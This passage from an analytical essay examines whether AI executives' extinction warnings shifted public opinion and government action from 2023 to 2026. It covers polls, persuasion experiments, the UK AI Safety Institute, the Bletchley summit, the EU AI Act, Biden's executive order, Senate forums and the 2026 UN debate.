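For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, asked voters how far they agreed with quotations from Altman, Marc Andreessen, Sacks, Senator Josh Hawley and Pope Leo XIV. Agreement was highest with the Pope and lowest with Andreessen. But the quotations were about different things, so the results may reflect what each man said rather than how much voters trusted him. Sixty percent agreed with the Pope that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", which is hard to object to, and 44 percent agreed with Hawley that AI is "against the working man".

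Randomised experiments have tested a different messenger, the chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people talked with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief. Some first read a short message implying that it was biased towards the political party they opposed. The chatbot still changed minds in this group, but it corrected beliefs 28% less than it did among people who had read a neutral message. By contrast, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labelling a policy argument as AI-written did not make it less persuasive.

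Perhaps a source loses less influence when people know who it is than when they have a reason to suspect it. If so, Altman's name alone would do little to weaken a warning, but hearing that he profits from it would remove part of its effect, though not all. This is a weak inference because it rests on two experiments on software. Political bias is a different charge from commercial interest, and people don't suspect ChatGPT of having a personal financial stake.

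Scientists might also struggle to win public trust if they replaced company heads as the voices of AI safety. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans in a national panel between 2023 and 2025 viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. People who thought this already partly agreed with Hinton's warning, but may have held his own role in AI science against him. However, people's politics predicted their view of AI scientists much less than their view of climate scientists, so scientists' warnings about AI may have received a fairer hearing across the parties than warnings about the climate.

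There may also be no single best speaker. In *There is not one public*, Bhatti and Wald (2026) surveyed 927 Americans about scientists who speak on extreme heat and on a foodborne disease. They sorted the respondents into five groups by how competent, honest and well-meaning they thought the scientists were. A scientist who convinces one group may not convince another, and the same is presumably true of a chief executive.

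### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who does not run an AI company, presented the extinction warning to an audience at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, and the last 13 minutes went to the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people present gave before and after the event.

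The audience chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The upward shift was strongest among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, of whom 9 raised their answer and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their answer, and 2 lowered it.

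Before the event, 93% of respondents agreed with the wording of the 2023 statement, and 96% did afterwards. For comparison, Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, in which 70% agreed, and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, in which about 40% did. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are not a representative sample of the public. They also answered on the assumption that companies would keep developing AI largely unimpeded, and some may have wanted to please the speaker, who was one of the two people running the survey.

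The evening shows that an hour of argument can shift newcomers' views, at least while they are still in the room. It can't show that they believed Soares because he was independent, since no similar audience heard the same talk from Amodei. Soares also had some interest of his own, as he had a book to sell.

An experiment to fill the gap would need about 1,600 people for each speaker, or 6,400 to compare a company head, a scientist, a former employee and an unnamed author. This assumes that about half of people accept the warning, and that changing the speaker raises or lowers that share by five percentage points. It would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that for their work on distraction. Even so, the experiment would only measure reactions to one message among people who had already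 listened to company heads for three years.

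## What governments did with the warnings

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, but only governments could make such standards compulsory. Company heads had been talking to presidents and prime ministers since the spring of 2023. Governments can respond to a warning by quoting it, hiring people to check it, or restraining the companies.

### Three chief executives at Downing Street

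On 24 May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis met Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, at 10 Downing Street. Time's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes a polite conversation about economic opportunities, after which Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

CAIS did not publish the statement until six days after the meeting, so Sunak may have heard about the signatures early, or Time's two sources may have merged separate memories. But the official record, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), confirms that Sunak and the CEOs discussed risks including "existential threats".

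Each company head agreed to let British officials test new models before release, a commitment no other government had yet obtained. These officials came from a task force that Britain had set up in April with an initial £100 million.

Sunak (2023) then read out the whole extinction statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, attributing it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts". He told people not to lose sleep over the risk and admitted that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders have a responsibility to act when "so many of the biggest developers" of a technology warn about it. It clearly mattered to Sunak that the people giving the warning were also building the technology.

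In the same speech he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", since nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute instead, so that companies would no longer be "marking their own homework".

The institute soon found that the company heads' promise did not cover the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Officials asked for the weights, and the companies refused. The government dropped the request, which officials privately conceded had been a mistake. The two sides settled on testing through the companies' own computers. The companies agreed not to log the tests, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information.

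By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three before launch, according to Time. The institute could find dangers but could not certify that a model was safe, and it often kept its results secret. No law required companies to cooperate or to fix the problems the testers found. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said it was hard to avoid depending on good relations with the companies "in a purely voluntary regime".

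The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the makers of the most powerful models, but Time later reported that it had not yet brought any to Parliament. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported the change alongside a government deal with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. A government that wants both early access to a company's models and its help with public services has two reasons to avoid conflict with it.

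Still, the institute has lasted and does useful work. CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe and the United States, writes that the institute was the only non-American body Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Claude Mythos in 2026. Within a week, the institute warned publicly that the model could break into previously secure critical infrastructure.

### The Bletchley summit

Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration and agreed to work together on the risks of the most capable AI, as ministers told the UK Parliament. The declaration placed no requirements on companies. Perrigo (2023) reported in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* that laboratories would give governments early access to their systems, but that there were few details. The article's headline described the progress as "limited,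 but meaningful".

Sunak had also proposed an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. His proposal led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews the evidence on AI safety for governments. Company heads had helped get the subject onto the summit's agenda, but an academic, Bengio, chaired the report.

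The AI Security Institute partly credits a company head for its existence. *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* says that Hassabis had asked governments to treat AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and that the British government then "responded" by launching the institute. It also mentions the summit and a warning from Britain's cyber-security agency. The institute's staff wrote this a year later, when they needed the companies' goodwill, so it is only modest evidence of what ministers were thinking in 2023.

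### Brussels already had a bill

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement six weeks before Sunak did. In her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September, von der Leyen (2023) attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She asked members to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible and proposed a global panel like the IPCC that would include technology companies as well as scientists.

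The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the 2023 statement cannot have been the reason for the law, though it may have helped von der Leyen speed up the bill's passage. The Act became law in 2024. Sunak and von der Leyen had both quoted the statement, but only the European Union had a bill ready to pass and ended up with binding rules.

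### What moved Biden

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and eight more joined in September. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) describes commitments ranging from telling users when content is AI-generated to testing systems thoroughly before release. The commitments themselves included no penalty for companies that broke them.

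President Biden's executive order of 30 October went further by using the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents emergency powers over industry, to make leading developers share their safety test results with the government. It also required federal agencies to write standards for testing and for labelling AI-generated content.

In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023), Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, explained the president's interest in AI without mentioning the extinction statement. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, which Reed said gave Biden "plenty more to worry about". The president had questioned scientists and civil-society groups as well as technology executives.

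Some of this happened before the company heads had said much in public. Good Morning America reports that Biden was shown ChatGPT and deepfakes in April 2023, and that Barack Obama later helped with the order. A profile of Reed, *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, describes a White House briefing that spring by Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who campaigns against the harms of technology.

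Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the companies' duty to report test results. Voluntary testing continued, as it did in London. ABC News reported in September 2026 that the federal testing body Biden had created, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was still evaluating some of the companies' models.

### Who was in the room

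The Senate subcommittee that heard Altman in May 2023 held six hearings on AI oversight over the next sixteen months. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) says that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, citing ten out of sixteen. However, the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses, only eight of them purely from the industry. Another five had past or partial ties to it, including Bengio and former OpenAI employee William Saunders, neither of whom was there to argue the industry's case.

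| Meetings | Total | Industry | Academia and civil society | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Senate hearings, 2023–24 | 21 witnesses | 8 | 4 | 5 with mixed or past industry ties, 3 from the media, 1 state official |
| First six Senate forums, 2023 | 108 guests | 44 | About 54 | About 10 |
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | 120 organisations | 40 | 46 | 27 governments, 7 international bodies |

The Bletchley figures come from counting the names in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which leaves out the British hosts. The guests included CAIS and the Future of Life Institute, but no trade union. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States. Companies were the largest group at the Senate meetings, but not a majority, and academics and campaigners outnumbered them at Bletchley. None of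 these figures measures who spoke longest or whom the politicians listened to.

Leach is more persuasive about what senators took from the hearings. Altman said AI might one day help to cure cancer but current systems could not. Two months later, Senator Blumenthal spoke of "enormously productive uses", such as curing cancer, and left out the qualification. He also dismissed a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen", although two of that day's witnesses, Bengio and Russell, had signed the letter asking for one. Leach concludes that senators had absorbed the industry's belief that AI's progress was inevitable. But some may have believed it already, and the study looks at only one subcommittee.

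The influence of famous names is easier to see in the Senate's "AI Insight Forums". Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine of these private meetings between September and December 2023, with 165 guests in all, according to Fortune (2023). More than 65 senators attended the first. About 60% of its 22 guests were well-known figures from large technology companies, including Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg. The senators could not ask questions. When Schumer asked the guests whether the government should regulate AI, they all raised their hands.

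The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about "doomsday scenarios". Its 17 guests included Bengio, Russell and Andrew Ng, while Anthropic and OpenAI sent senior staff instead of their chief executives. Miller lists only two senators who attended besides the four hosts. Far more senators had attended the first forum, with its famous executives, than came to discuss the danger those executives had publicized. But the first forum was also a novelty, and the eighth was held on the same day as another, so the absence of famous executives can't explain the whole drop.

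Schumer began the eighth forum by giving each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)", the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence. Russell told Miller that several people had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest. If his impression is right, most guests with such an interest wanted senators to worry less about extinction. Guests also said the group quickly rejected the theory that the warnings were a bid for regulatory capture.

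Congress's attention to AI did not lead to legislation. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* counted eight more hearings and three Senate briefings after Altman's first testimony. In December, Axios (2023) judged that Congress's approach to AI was not much clearer than it had been six months earlier.

Congress had also moved away from what Altman asked for. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), the industry trade group's study of 28 hearings, found that lawmakers began the year talking about a new federal agency and ended it favouring risk-based rules for each sector. The trade group had reason to welcome that change, but its description fits what followed. The later approach was closer to what IBM's Christina Montgomery had recommended than to Altman's plan, though she had received much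 less attention.

### The split of autumn 2026

When Altman and Amodei took their fears to the Security Council in September 2026, governments reacted in opposite ways. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the company heads were right and were telling governments that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". His argument was close to Sunak's, though he was from the other main party. According to ABC News, he promised that Britain would put control of AI at the centre of the G20's discussions when it leads that group of large economies in 2027, and would seek a single set of global safety standards.

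The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for international regulation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was more concerned about countries forming technological cliques and wanted them to promote open-source models.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected both a pause and new global governance. Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. Yet his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had discussed with China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026) in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*. Bessent announced this before Altman asked the UN Security Council for something similar, so Altman's speech did not prompt it.

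On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China, the two governments with the most power over advanced AI, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

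Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries on 23 November to agree within twelve months on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue it. He also had little power to make them agree. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, had said in September that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" on AI, though nobody had yet excluded it.

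### Did the company heads make the difference?

Company heads clearly gained access to governments, and two European leaders cited the statement those executives had signed as a reason to act. It is harder to show that governments did anything they would not otherwise have done. Britain's task force, Biden's introduction to deepfakes and work on the AI Act all came before the statement, so it could at most have changed the size, speed or emphasis of plans already under way.

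ChatGPT is the most obvious rival explanation. In *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety*, written for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2023) presents the order as a response to public anxiety after ChatGPT and similar programs appeared. Scientists were lobbying too, and Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories that Sunak quoted. In 2026 governments were also reacting to the attack on Hugging Face, which would have alarmed them even if Altman and Amodei had said nothing.

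Early testing of models is the best candidate for something only company heads could have delivered, because no professor could have offered Sunak an unreleased model. The companies could also set the terms of that testing, as the argument over model weights showed.

Domestic politics seems to have shaped government responses more than the company heads did. American, British and European leaders heard much the same warning from the same men, but the United States issued an order that a later president could revoke, Britain set up a testing institute, and the European Union passed a law. American policy reversed when the president changed, although the company heads were the same. The warnings may still have had a smaller effect, since all three governments might have done less without them.

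Congress's response to another AI danger supports the same conclusion. In 2025 it passed a law against publishing intimate deepfakes without consent, but it had passed nothing comparable on extinction risk. Deepfakes had identifiable victims, and there was little need for famous spokesmen.

Better evidence could come from drafts of Sunak's speeches from before and after 30 May 2023, which would show whether the statement changed his plans. Sunak, Reed or the summit's organisers might also say in memoirs whose warnings convinced them. As a rough experiment, researchers could check whether the senators who went to hear the executives at the first Senate forum later sponsored more AI safety bills than the third or so who stayed away. They would have to allow for how interested each senator had been beforehand.

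The government papers will take longer to become public. The public can begin requesting Biden's White House records in January 2030, although advice to the president may stay closed until 2037. British cabinet papers from 2023 are not due at the National Archives until the 2040s.
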